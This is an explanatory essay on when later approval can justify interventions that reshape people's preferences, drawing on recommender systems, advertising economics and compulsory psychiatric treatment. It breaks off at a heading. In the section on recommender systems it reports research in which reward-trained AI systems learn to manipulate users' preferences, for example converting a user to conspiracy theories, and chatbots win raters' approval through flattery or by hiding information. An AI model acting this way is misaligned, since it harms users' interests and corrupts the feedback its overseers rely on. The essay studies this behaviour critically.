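# Tests of legitimacy for interventions that change the preferences of the people who later approve them

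## How an intervention can produce the approval it later receives

Schools, advertisers, psychiatrists, city governments and the recommender systems that fill social media feeds all change what people want. An *intervention* here means any act, system or policy that changes what the people it affects want or value. When those people are later asked whether the change was for the better, they judge it by the preferences they have now, which the intervention may have shaped. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence researchers have proposed several tests for deciding when such approval counts in favour of an intervention.

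A woman joins a video app for cooking lessons and long interviews. The ranking software shows her more and more short clips of strangers quarrelling, because most people keep watching them. After six months, she enjoys the clips and finds the interviews slow. When the company surveys its users, she gives the feed five stars, and the company cites the average rating as proof that the feed gives people what they want. Nobody has lied, since she does enjoy the clips and would be annoyed to lose them.

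The circle runs like this:

1. The company runs the feed, which is the intervention.
2. The feed leaves the woman with *altered preferences*: preferences she holds because of the feed and would not otherwise hold.
3. Judging by those preferences, she gives the feed her *later approval*, an endorsement that comes after the intervention has had its effect.
4. The company offers her approval as the justification for step 1.

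None of the first three steps requires the change to have benefited her. If the clips had left her more irritable and worse informed, but just as fond of them, the company would still have received the same five-star rating.

Software can learn to produce the approval it later receives without anyone planning it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen through ordinary training. Some recommender systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward, usually clicks or some other sign of engagement. Each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. If a sequence of videos would change those preferences and make the user click more, showing it earns the system more reward. In the paper's worked example, a user called Bob would at first rate an exposure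 to conspiracy theories at −100. The exposure converts him, and he then rates each further one at +100. Over three or more rounds, a system that adds up his ratings gets a higher total by converting him.

Ratings given in hindsight are no safer. Alice, another of their characters, tells an AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and endorses the assistant's influence on her, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

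Economists recognize the same circularity in public policy. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) point out that a policy that shapes preferences also shapes the standard economists then use to evaluate it.

### When approval is evidence

Later approval can still be worth something. It depends on what people would have said if the intervention had been a bad one. Approval is *independent evidence* when it would have been less likely had the intervention been bad, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the size of the effect:

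P(good | approval) = P(approval | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(approval | good) × P(good) + P(approval | bad) × P(bad)]

Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.5 that an intervention was good, and 90% of people would approve of a good one. If only 30% would approve of a bad one, a person's approval raises the probability to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. But if the intervention makes people approve of it whether or not it is good, so that 85% would approve of a bad one, equally sincere approval raises the probability only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.425), or about 0.51.

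| Share who would approve of a bad intervention | Probability it was good, after one person approves | Probability it was good, after one person disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 85% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 |

In the bottom row, a bad intervention is more likely to win approval than a good one, so approval is weak evidence that an intervention is bad. This may also happen in practice. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that such training can lead a model to win raters' approval by flattering them or hiding information.

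To judge a product from a company's report of 90% satisfaction, an evaluator also needs to know what share of users would have been satisfied with a bad product, and a satisfaction survey cannot measure that. A bigger survey helps less than one might hope. Suppose 90% of people would approve of a good intervention and 85% would approve of a bad one. Ten approvals in a row would raise the probability that the intervention is good from 0.5 to only about 0.64, even if the answers were independent given the intervention's quality. Thousands of answers could in principle distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 85%, but only if the evaluator already knew both rates to within a few points.

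The philosopher L. A. Paul describes the limiting case in a 2014 talk, *The Transformative Experience*. She imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they all say that it is fabulous and that a mere human cannot understand what it is like. If becoming a vampire is itself enough to make anyone glad of it, they would say this whether or not a vampire's life is a good one. The approval rates for good and bad options are then equal, and a prior of 0.5 stays at 0.5 however many vampires one asks. A milder effect may occur in everyday choices. In the discussion after the talk, Molly Crockett said that, according to a good deal of psychological evidence, people come to prefer the things they have chosen. That alone would raise the approval rate for bad options, even without manipulation.

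### Evidence of a good outcome, or the good outcome itself

These calculations assume that an intervention is good or bad independently of anyone's approval of it. Consistent with this assumption, *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) denies that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. It argues that preferences reliably indicate what is good for people when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

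Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists Hausman's three conditions: the person has true beliefs about the available alternatives, is competent to evaluate what is good for her, and chooses with her own well-being in view. An intervention that alters preferences can cause any of them to fail. The woman with the video app may not know what she would otherwise be watching. Six months of clips may have made her worse at judging what she gets from a long interview. She may give five stars out of loyalty to a presenter she has grown fond of. Replacing the survey with a record of what she does makes little difference, even though economists tend to trust choices over words because a chooser has to live with the result. When she opens the app every evening, she is still acting on preferences the app gave her.

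*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), an article on how to assess climate policy, offers a thought experiment that supports treating approval as no more than evidence. Suppose a miracle removes a person's desire for something good and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Whatever made the thing good for her is still there, so it is still good for her. The argument also seems to apply when a desire is added, since giving someone a taste for clips of quarrelling strangers does not improve the clips. A defender of the feed can reply that the viewer's enjoyment is new and real. That is true, but then the enjoyment is what counts in the feed's favour, and an evaluator can weigh it against her lost sleep or her lost interest in cooking without treating her five-star rating as decisive.

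Hersch accepts for the sake of argument that choices can be evidence of well-being, but objects that life-satisfaction surveys, life expectancy and literacy rates can claim to be evidence of it on much the same grounds. When these kinds of evidence disagree, Hausman's account gives a policy-maker no way to decide which to believe. This problem applies to altered preferences, because the evidence disagrees when people love a feed that makes them ill.

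Other writers hold that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for a version based on informed preferences. On such a view, getting what she wants makes the woman better off to that extent, so her satisfaction isn't evidence of some further fact about her welfare. Bayes' rule can't be applied until someone decides which preferences count: the ones she had when she joined, the ones she has now, or the ones she would have had without the app. Requiring the preferences to be informed deals with deceit, but she need not be misinformed about anything.

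Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (first printed in 1982; 2010 online edition) challenges utilitarians to explain why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when the process that closed off a choice may also have shaped the wants. The fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour. If we count only his present wants, he has lost nothing by going without the grapes.

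Paul describes a happily child-free person who expects to dislike being a parent but learns from (stipulated) research that people like her come to think parenthood the best way to live. Her present self favours one life and the parent she would become favours the other. In such cases, either preference is a defensible standard for judging the choice. Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply this to law in *As Judged by Themselves*. They argue that a policy-maker who promises to make people better off by their own judgement has promised nothing definite in these cases, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

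### Learning something, or coming to want something else

Some changes of mind don't weaken later approval as evidence for an intervention, and can even strengthen it. If a person opposed a policy because she expected it to ruin the local shops, and supports it after the shops survive, her preferences are the same and she has learned more about the policy's effects.

In 2007, Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Residents protested, but approval was high once the car-free zone existed. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* considers two explanations. People may have learned that the shops would stay open, or they may favour whichever arrangement is in place, in which case the city could repeatedly reverse their approval by lifting and restoring the ban. Approval after the fact deserves more weight than the protests if people learned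 about the policy's effects, but if they favour the status quo, it only reflects which policy is in force.

The article also gives a case in which no fact changes. An energy-efficient appliance offers an even chance of saving €1,500 or losing €1,000. A buyer who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains values it at 750 − 1,000, or −€250, and declines. Then the government permits only efficient appliances. The buyer comes to see the gamble as normal, stops weighing the losses double, and now values the same appliance at 750 − 500, or +€250. She approves of the mandate, although she has learned nothing new about appliances.

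Real cases are seldom so easy to classify, partly because one experience can both teach a person something and change what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses the example of falling in love for the first time, which is the only way to find out what love is like and also tends to change a person's priorities. Paul's smaller example is durian, a fruit that some people find repulsive and others find delicious. No description can tell you which group you will be in, so you have to taste it to find out. Tasting durian leaves the rest of your life unchanged, but having a first child does not, so a parent who says "now I understand" may be reporting new knowledge, new priorities, or a mixture of the two that she cannot separate.

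Preferences are also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues note that the methods AI developers use to infer them from behaviour pick up beliefs, moods, appetite and error as well. A developer using such a method can wrongly infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that a man who has just eaten no longer likes breakfast. Even a developer who managed to track beliefs separately would have to stop the system from raising its score by giving people false ones. Classifying a change as a change in belief therefore does not show that it is legitimate, but it does make the change easier to check, because one can compare a belief with the facts. There is no equally simple check on a new taste for watching strangers quarrel.

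### Why discarding altered preferences is no answer

A cautious evaluator might refuse to count any preference that the intervention produced. An intervention could then no longer be justified by approval it had created, but the rule would also discount the views of anyone whom a teacher brought to love mathematics or a friend persuaded to care about birds. Some products, such as tutoring software and therapy chatbots, are largely meant to change the user. The people whom the rule excludes are also often the ones who know most, just as only people who have eaten durian know what it tastes like.

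Relying on people's earlier preferences does not avoid the problem, because those were also shaped by parents, schools, advertisers and lack of opportunity, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Nora Ammann's series of posts *The Value Change Problem* therefore identifies two dangers from AI systems: they may cause illegitimate changes in people's values, and they may prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that always held a user to the wishes he stated on the first day would avoid the first danger but create the second. This outcome is called *lock-in*, the fixing of a person's present preferences so that later, legitimate changes of mind are ignored or prevented.

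A middle course is to count altered preferences only when they fit the rest of what a person cares about. Simon takes cake at the office cafeteria, but when he is training for a marathon he regrets it and says he prefers fruit. The preference for fruit fits his regret and his marathon plans, so it is the one to count. This test works well for small interventions, like moving the cake to a lower shelf, because they leave his marathon plans unchanged. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* argues that it fails for large interventions, which can change the surrounding attitudes along with the preference. A car-free city may change how much people like being outdoors and how they value a slower journey to work. A feed that someone reads for hours a day could plausibly have as broad an effect on their attitudes.

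Carroll and colleagues argue that an evaluator cannot, in general, judge an intervention's legitimacy from the pattern of approval before and after it. They compare Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, who is lying tired on the couch with her phone. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She does not want the nudge, but once energised she approves of being nudged, even on future days when she will not want it. The two cases have the same structure and the same numbers, yet most people would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, and many would let the trainer nudge Diana. Whatever justifies treating the cases differently must therefore come from something other than the record of who approved and when.

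The proposed tests differ in what they bring in from outside. Most judge the outcome from a chosen *standpoint*, meaning a set of preferences held at some time or in some condition.

- Under the prior-preference test, an evaluator goes by what people wanted, or consented to, before the intervention.
- Under the later-approval test, she goes by what they say afterwards, as when a psychiatrist hopes for a patient's eventual thanks.
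- The counterfactual test asks what people would have wanted had the intervention never happened.
- For the removal test, someone takes the intervention away and asks people again.
- The process test looks at how the preferences changed, whatever they changed to.
- An intervention passes the agreement test only if every relevant standpoint, before and after, prefers it to doing nothing.

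## Advertising judged by tastes before and after it

Economists argued about altered preferences long before recommender systems existed, because advertising raises the same problem. A firm runs a campaign that makes people want its product, then points to its sales as proof that it gives people what they want.

### Wants that production creates

The best-known attack on this reasoning is in Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (first published in 1958; 1998 edition), which disputes the belief that a rich country should keep producing more consumer goods because consumers want them. Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If the man did nothing to bring on the demons, it makes sense to find him the goods. But if he cultivated them himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, he might do better to reduce the number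 of demons than to buy more goods.

Galbraith thought that in affluent societies, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them too. He called this the dependence effect. It works partly through emulation, as people come to want what their neighbours have, and partly through advertising, on which he put total spending in 1987 at about $110 billion. Econlib's biographical article *John Kenneth Galbraith* points out that he accepted there could be a good case for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins. He objected to the same process creating wants and then satisfying them. He compared economists who ignore this to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to fill them.

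This leads Galbraith to the modest conclusion that economists can't assume people are better off at a higher level of production, because the extra output may only meet extra wants that came with it. He also concludes, much more boldly, that if nobody would want a product without advertising, its utility apart from the advertising is zero. He takes the success of advertising as a sign that the wants it creates are not urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

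Friedrich Hayek, an economist and leading defender of free markets, replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (first printed in 1961; 2012 online copy) that the bold conclusion doesn't follow. He argued that our innate wants probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. Nobody wanted novels before they existed. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope depended on someone having written the books, and schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature. If a want is worthless because the supplier created it, then literature and the other arts are worthless too.

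That refutes the claim about zero utility. The claim about urgency is nearly as weak, since governments have had to advertise vaccines, which matter a great deal. But Hayek's example does not successfully defend the argument that Galbraith was attacking. If a school could make its pupils love any book it chose, their love of Austen would be no evidence that Austen was worth teaching. Their enthusiasm is some evidence because the lessons often fail, and presumably fail more often with worse books. Galbraith's modest conclusion therefore still holds that demand can't justify making a product if the producer would have created that demand as easily for a bad product as for a good one.

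Much then depends on how much control producers have, as Hayek acknowledges. He grants that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, "Professor Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity". But he denies that any producer can, because each firm's campaign competes with those of its rivals and with the example of other consumers, and the buyer still chooses among all the offers.

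Competition between brands is only a partial answer, because rival car makers' advertising might make everyone want a car even if it fails to win over each other's customers. Lambin's 1976 study of 107 brands in eight Western European countries gives Hayek some support. It found that advertising raised a brand's own sales, but found only limited evidence that it raised total demand for the industry's products. However, those data come mainly from the 1960s, when everyone watching a programme saw the same commercials. Chirat (2024), in *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society*, argues that online behavioural advertising, which targets people using records of what they do online, strengthens the dependence effect.

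### One purchase, two verdicts

Neither Galbraith nor Hayek offers a way to calculate whether a particular campaign did more good than harm. This is difficult even for a single buyer, because the result depends on whether his earlier or later tastes are used. Suppose he would pay at most $10 for a pair of trainers before a campaign and at most $15 after it, and he then buys a pair for $12. He has lost $2 by his earlier tastes but gained $3 by his later ones.

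Including the firm's gains or losses doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Suppose the trainers cost $11 to make and the firm spent $1 on advertising to the buyer, so that it breaks even. Society is then $2 worse off or $3 better off, depending on whether the economist uses the buyer's tastes from before or after the advertising. The buyer will say he is pleased with his trainers, but he is judging them by his later tastes.

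Dorothea Braithwaite (1928) judged advertising by people's earlier tastes, arguing that it distorts their choices away from what they truly value. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, avoided choosing between earlier and later tastes by calculating advertising's effect on welfare with each and looking for conclusions that held both times. Each calculation used the same tastes to value the world with the extra advertising and the world without it.

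### How the two standards can agree

The simplest case has a monopolist with constant costs per unit. Advertising makes people willing to pay more, and the firm raises both its price and its output in response. Welfare is consumers' gains plus the firm's earnings, minus the cost of the advertising. Counting the monopolist's profits in full favors advertising.

Suppose a firm can sell *q* thousand pairs of trainers at a price of 20 − *q* dollars, and each pair costs $10 to make. Its most profitable price is $15, at which it sells 5,000 pairs. A small advertising campaign adds $1 to what people would pay for each pair, and a large one adds $10.

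| | Small campaign | Large campaign |
|---|---|---|
| New price | $15.50 | $20 |
| Pairs sold | 5,500 | 10,000 |
| Firm's extra profit, before paying for the campaign | $5,250 | $75,000 |
| Social gain by earlier tastes, before paying for the campaign | $2,375 | $12,500 |
| Social gain by later tastes, before paying for the campaign | $2,875 | $62,500 |

If the small campaign costs $4,000, the firm will run it and make an extra $1,250. Yet society loses $1,625 by the earlier tastes and $1,125 by the later ones. The firm comes out ahead because it now charges 50 cents more on each of the 5,000 pairs it was already selling. That brings in $2,500, but the money comes straight out of its customers' pockets, so it adds nothing to the total. For small campaigns, either standard gives roughly the same formula:

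change in welfare ≈ change in the firm's profit − (units sold before × rise in price)

The two standards differ only in the value they place on the extra pairs. In the small campaign, the difference is $1 on each of 500 pairs, or $500 in total. A smaller campaign reduces both the change in tastes and the number of extra pairs, so this difference shrinks much faster than the effect of the price rise.

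The same formula shows why a monopolist advertises too much. A firm that maximizes profit keeps spending until the last dollar of advertising brings in only a dollar of extra profit. At that point, a little more advertising leaves its profit unchanged but raises the price, which hurts customers. Slightly less advertising would therefore improve welfare, judged by either the old tastes or the new. Dixit and Norman extend their analysis to oligopoly and to monopolistic competition, in which many firms sell slightly different products.

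Because the earlier and later tastes lead to the same judgment, there is no need to decide which have authority. The campaign itself produced the later tastes, and the extra sales look better by them than by the earlier ones. An advertiser may object that critics are relying on people's outdated preferences, but using the new ones would not change the judgment.

However, this agreement is limited. If the large campaign costs $40,000, society is $27,500 worse off judged by the earlier tastes and $22,500 better off judged by the later ones, and the method provides no way to choose between these figures. Both standards would still favour slightly reducing a profit-maximizing firm's spending, but they disagree about whether the firm should have run the campaign at all. The comparison works best when advertising hardly changes what people want, but the hard cases are those where an intervention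 changes it a lot.

### Objections from existing customers and new ones

The result also depends on advertising raising the price. If higher sales let a firm cut its costs and charge less, the price term in the formula changes sign, and a campaign can benefit society more than it benefits the firm. Studies of actual markets have found that advertising raises prices in some cases and lowers them in others.

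Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, raised the more basic objection that the calculation ignores the pleasure advertising adds to things people were already buying. Before a campaign, a woman might value her trainers at $13 and pay $11 for them. After it, she values them at $16 and pays $12. On Dixit and Norman's method, she has lost $1 by either standard because she pays a dollar more for the same shoes. But her surplus, the difference between what the shoes are worth to her and what she pays, has risen from $2 to $4. If the campaign has made the shoes prestigious and she enjoys the prestige, leaving out that gain looks like a mistake.

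Dixit and Norman (1979) published a two-page reply in the same issue of the journal. Their original method implies a defence. The $2 gain comes from subtracting a surplus measured by her old tastes from one measured by her new tastes, which assumes that a dollar's worth of satisfaction means the same thing under both. The calculation also counts every increase in what people would pay as a benefit of the advertising, whatever caused the increase. A campaign that made people more anxious to own the right trainers would count as making them better off. The defence is a sound objection to automatically treating higher valuations as gains, but it doesn't show that the woman's enjoyment of the prestige is worth nothing.

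Shapiro (1980), in a further comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap in the half of the argument that uses the later tastes. Dixit and Norman's calculation assumes that the goods sold before the campaign went to the people who would value them most *after* it. This assumption is harmless with only one consumer, but usually false with several. Suppose Ann values a tent at $16 and owns one. A campaign raises Ben's valuation from $10 to $20, and he buys a second tent. By the later tastes, his purchase adds $20 of value. A calculation based on total demand assumes that the first tent had already gone to Ben, so it values the second at Ann's $16. Advertising that brings in new enthusiasts can therefore do more good by the later standard than Dixit and Norman allow, and the two standards may give different results even for small campaigns.

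Some of these new buyers may not have known the product existed. Their tastes haven't changed, and it would be odd to disregard what they gain from hearing about it.

### Advertising as something people consume

Another response is to deny that tastes change. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposed explaining behaviour without appealing to differences in taste. Becker and Murphy, in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), applied a similar idea to advertising. On their account, a consumer has one stable set of preferences that covers advertisements as well as products. Her utility is *U*(*A*, *X*, *Y*), where *A* is the advertising, *X* the advertised product and *Y* everything else. *A* and *X* are complements, which means that having more of one makes an additional unit of the other worth more to her. *A* itself may be either a good, which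 she would pay to have more of, or a bad, which she would pay to avoid.

The original buyer's case shows why that last distinction is needed. He would pay $10 for the trainers without the campaign and $15 with it, but the campaign could have raised the amount in at least two ways.

| | The campaign makes the trainers more enjoyable | The campaign makes him discontented without them |
|---|---|---|
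| No campaign, no trainers | $0 | $0 |
| Campaign, no trainers | $0 | −$5 |
| Campaign and trainers | $15 | $10 |
| Most he would pay for them after the campaign | $15 | $15 |
| Where he ends up after paying $12 | +$3 | −$2 |

An advertisement can make people feel like basketball stars when they wear a pair of shoes, or it can make them discontented with what they already own. Both kinds of advertisement are equally good complements to the product, so the firm's sales records would be identical. Quiggin (2006) makes this point in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* against those who concentrate on the pleasant case.

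Becker and Murphy's theory can distinguish the two columns by valuing the advertising separately. In the first column, the consumer would pay up to $3 for the campaign. In the second, he would have to be paid at least $2 to put up with it. Television is similar to the second case, because the programmes compensate viewers for watching the commercials. Quiggin concludes that, by this test, most of what we usually call advertising is a bad.

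Becker and Murphy say there can be too much or too little advertising, depending on several variables. A monopolist may advertise too little if people enjoy the advertisements and the price doesn't rise, because the firm can't charge for all the enjoyment it provides.

The theory gives clear answers because it assumes that a single set of preferences can rank life with the campaign against life without it, which is what was in dispute. If the campaign changes what the buyer cares about, the amount he would pay to have it or avoid it depends on when someone asks him. He may want to avoid it beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Treating his preferences as stable means either choosing one of these answers or assuming that they never differ.

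The theory also works only if people know what they are accepting. A viewer who sits through commercials to watch a football match shows that the match is worth it to her only if she has some idea of what the commercials will do to her. Even then, she has no such choice about a poster on a passing bus. In Stigler and Becker's earlier version, advertising can work by making a household believe, correctly or incorrectly, that it gets more from a product. If that belief is false, the household's willingness to pay is poor evidence of a benefit.

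Dixit and Norman's comparison uses the same buyers' tastes at two times, measured by what they would pay before the campaign and after it. The campaign has shaped only the later tastes, although older advertising may well have shaped the earlier ones. A bad campaign could easily pass a test based on the later tastes alone, since it would only have to make people want the product enough. The agreement test therefore requires a campaign to pass by both sets of tastes. This is harder for a bad campaign, but it could still pass if years of previous advertising had already made people want the product.

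## Compulsory psychiatric treatment, earlier consent and later thanks

A woman who has hardly slept for a week believes that her neighbours are pumping gas through the walls. She refuses to go to hospital. Her doctors detain her and give her antipsychotic drugs, and two months later she says that she was ill and is glad somebody stepped in.

The agreement test would have ruled out the patient's compulsory treatment, because she opposed it on the day she was admitted. Defenders of compulsory treatment have therefore looked for a patient's approval at other times, either after she recovers or before she falls ill.

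### Betting on the patient's thanks

In *Mental Health and Law: A System in Transition* (1975), Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, proposed what he called the *thank-you theory* of civil commitment, the legal procedure for detaining someone in a psychiatric hospital. American law was then moving towards detaining only dangerous people, but Stone wanted hospitals to detain people whom treatment would help. He required a reliable diagnosis of severe illness, a prospect of serious distress, an effective treatment that the hospital could provide, and a refusal of treatment caused by the illness. He also required that a reasonable man, as ill as the patient, would give up some freedom in that institution in exchange for the results it usually achieved.

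Despite the theory's name, a patient's later thanks don't determine whether the admission was legitimate. The psychiatrist has to decide before any thanks can be given, by predicting how a reasonable man would respond. If a particular patient leaves hospital furious, the admission may still have met every condition. A hospital that locks people up without treating them fails the test, however grateful its patients are.

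The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had made a related suggestion about parents in *Paternalism* in 1972. He described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see their wisdom. He called the basis for this *future-oriented consent*, meaning what the child will come to welcome, even if he doesn't welcome it now. Dworkin intended this as a limit on parents' power, since it doesn't justify restrictions that they can't expect the child to accept one day.

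Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, based a theory for adults as well as children on consent. It covers coercion whose main purpose is to protect or promote the welfare of the person coerced. Such coercion seems to violate a right to be left alone, but people can give up a right by consenting. On Carter's account, the coercion is justified if the person explicitly consented beforehand or gives *subsequent consent*, which means that they explicitly consent afterwards or would do so if asked or given a relevant piece of information. A patient who never thinks about her admission again can therefore count as having consented to it.

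Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, found it mysterious how consent on Friday could waive a right that someone had overridden on Monday. In a later book, he added that a patient might be struck by lightning before she could consent, so whether her doctors had acted rightly would depend on chance.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that to consent is not to mind. Someone who consents gives up her claim to complain or seek compensation, and she can do that before or after the event. As for the lightning, we can judge doctors by what actually happens or by what they reasonably expect, but we must apply the same standard to prior and subsequent consent. If only the facts matter, luck also determines whether a surgeon who relies on a forged consent form has acted wrongly. If reasonable expectations matter, neither the surgeon nor the psychiatrist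 has done wrong. But on this second view, as Chwang acknowledges, the psychiatrist's authority comes from her justified expectation of consent, so she needs to know how often patients do consent.

Consent in this sense differs from thanks. In one of Chwang's examples, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still make him pay for the bag. Likewise, a patient can be glad she recovered and still hold that her doctors wronged her.

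### When the treatment produces the consent

If later consent were always enough, a doctor could justify any treatment by brainwashing the patient into accepting it. Carter (1974) recognises this problem in her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, and holds that consent is sufficient unless someone gained it by "warping" the subject's preferences, or it rests on missing information or a logical error.

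This restriction excludes far too much if it means that consent caused by the intervention doesn't count. John Stuart Mill imagined an official who has no time to warn a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, and so seizes him. The man is glad afterwards only because the official stopped him and told him about the bridge. Similarly, the woman in hospital approves of her treatment because the drugs ended her delusions.

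If the restriction excludes only consent that comes from warped preferences, the consent of the man on the bridge still counts. But the restriction then needs a definition of warping, and consent can't provide one, because the brainwashed patient consents to having been brainwashed. Carter wanted to base her theory on consent, but she needs a process test to decide which consent counts.

Chwang thinks this is not a special problem for later consent. A mad scientist could also brainwash someone today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, and nobody concludes that prior consent is worthless. Every theory of consent has to exclude some ways of obtaining it, and he excludes brainwashing because it bypasses the person's rational faculties. He accepts that he leaves "nebulous" exactly which causes are acceptable. The difficulty is greatest with children, because those raised in a cult and those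 raised well both grow into their parents' values without having had a chance to object.

The parallel with prior consent leaves out a difference in timing. An operation can't cause the consent a patient gave the day before, so a surgeon who wants to manufacture that consent has to use some other means, and such fraud is only occasional. Later consent always follows treatment, so the treatment itself may have produced it, even if nobody intended that.

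Bypassing the rational faculties also works poorly as a criterion in psychiatry. Antipsychotic drugs act on the brain directly, as a drug for brainwashing would, yet they may leave a patient better able to reason. It is more useful to ask whether the patient would have withheld her consent if the treatment had been bad. A patient whose delusions have gone can still complain that the nurses were cruel or that the drugs made her shake, whereas one whom the drugs have made docile will complain of nothing. On this reading, Carter's restriction is principled because it excludes consent that a bad intervention would also have received. However, nobody can tell from one patient's thanks whether they meet this standard.

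### What patients say weeks and months later

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 American psychiatric patients, some of them formally voluntary, within two days of admission. They interviewed 267 of these patients again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of those who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 52% now said that they had needed it. Only 5% of those who had originally said they needed it now said that they hadn't.

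But patients felt as coerced at the second interview as at the first, and their attitudes to the hospital had not improved. Those who had felt coerced did not seem grateful, even when they now believed they had needed to be there. This counts against a literal reading of Stone's phrase. It is also a slight reason to trust the patients' judgement, because a treatment that simply made people agreeable would presumably have improved all their answers.

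Two larger studies followed only involuntarily admitted patients. *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2009) covered England. *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (Priebe and other colleagues, 2010) covered 11 European countries.

| Study | Patients at the start | Reached at last interview | Share who approved |
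|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 433 interviewed | 267, four to eight weeks after discharge | 52% of those who had denied needing hospital now said they had needed it |
| Priebe and colleagues, England | 1,570 admitted, of whom half gave a first interview | About 400, after a year | 40% considered the admission justified |
| Priebe and colleagues, 11 countries | 2,326 interviewed | 1,613, after three months | 46% to 86%, depending on the country, thought it right |

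The English figure of 40% is based on interviews with about a quarter of the original 1,570 patients. Around 160 patients, or 10% of the 1,570, called their admission justified. The true share was therefore 10% if every patient the researchers did not interview disapproved, and about 85% if all of them approved. Neither extreme is likely, but the direction of the error is hard to guess. Patients who hate psychiatric services have good reason to refuse an interview about them, and those who have recovered and gone back to work may be too busy for one.

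On these figures, a psychiatrist in England who knew nothing else about a patient could not reasonably expect her to call the admission justified a year later. Knowing more about a particular patient might make that expectation reasonable, even though the average is poor. Carter suggested looking at whether the interference fits the person's lasting aims, whether her incompetence is temporary, and whether she will soon gain information that she now lacks.

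### The patients who never approve

The 40% approval rate does not show what share of admissions were justified, because that share also depends on how often people later approve of a justified admission and how often they approve of an unjustified one. The studies measure only the overall rate, and nobody knows the other two. If those were 70% and 30%, a quarter of the admissions would have been justified. If they were 45% and 20%, four-fifths would have been.

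Some patients who disapprove are probably still ill. Psychiatrists call a patient's recognition of her own illness "insight", and a doctor may treat thanks as a sign of insight and complaint as a sign that the illness persists. If he does so automatically, nothing the patient says can count against the admission, so her thanks can't count in its favour. To discount a complaint, he needs other evidence that the patient is still ill, such as the woman's continued belief in the gas.

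Others may have recovered and still disapprove. C. L. Ten argues, in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, that this need not mean the doctors were wrong. In his example, the man on the unsafe bridge condemns the person who stopped him. Ten thinks this makes any further interference wrong, but the first remains justified as long as nobody knew that the man would not consent. This seems right about a single emergency. The argument is a weaker defence of doctors who admit the same patient for the third time after she has twice recovered and told them that they should have left her alone.

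Ten's argument also makes later consent unnecessary. Stopping the man is justified because his decision was impaired when he made it, and his later opinion matters as a guide to how to treat him next time. A hospital that took this view would still have a reason to survey its patients, but it couldn't dismiss the ones who disapprove.

Defenders of compulsory treatment hope that when patients do approve, it is because they have recovered, since a person who no longer has delusions knows something about her earlier state that she couldn't see then. Patients may also approve out of gratitude towards kind staff, though Gardner and colleagues found little sign of this. Others may approve under pressure, since a detained patient may learn that agreeing she was ill helps her get out, and after discharge she may worry about being sent back. Interviewing people after they have left hospital reduces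 this pressure but doesn't remove it.

Some results suggest that approval depends on the quality of care. In England, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to call the admission justified a year later. In the European study, approval still differed between countries after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. If patients approve more often when hospitals are better, their approval is at least partly independent evidence. But some people are easier to please than others, and patients in some countries may defer more to doctors, which would produce the same pattern.

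None of the three studies had a comparison group of similar people whom doctors had decided not to admit. It would help to ask such people, a year later, whether they wished someone had taken them to hospital. They would have lived through the same kind of illness, and a compulsory admission could not have produced their answers.

It also matters when patients are interviewed. In the European study, the share who approved ranged from 39% to 71% after one month and was higher after three months. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what we should say about a person who becomes grateful for an intervention and later regrets it. Chwang replies that people also change their minds before an intervention, and that the latest answer isn't always the best one, as when a man says no while sober and yes while drunk. That is a reason to consider what condition a patient was in when she answered,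 and it applies equally to what she said before she fell ill.

### Consent given in advance

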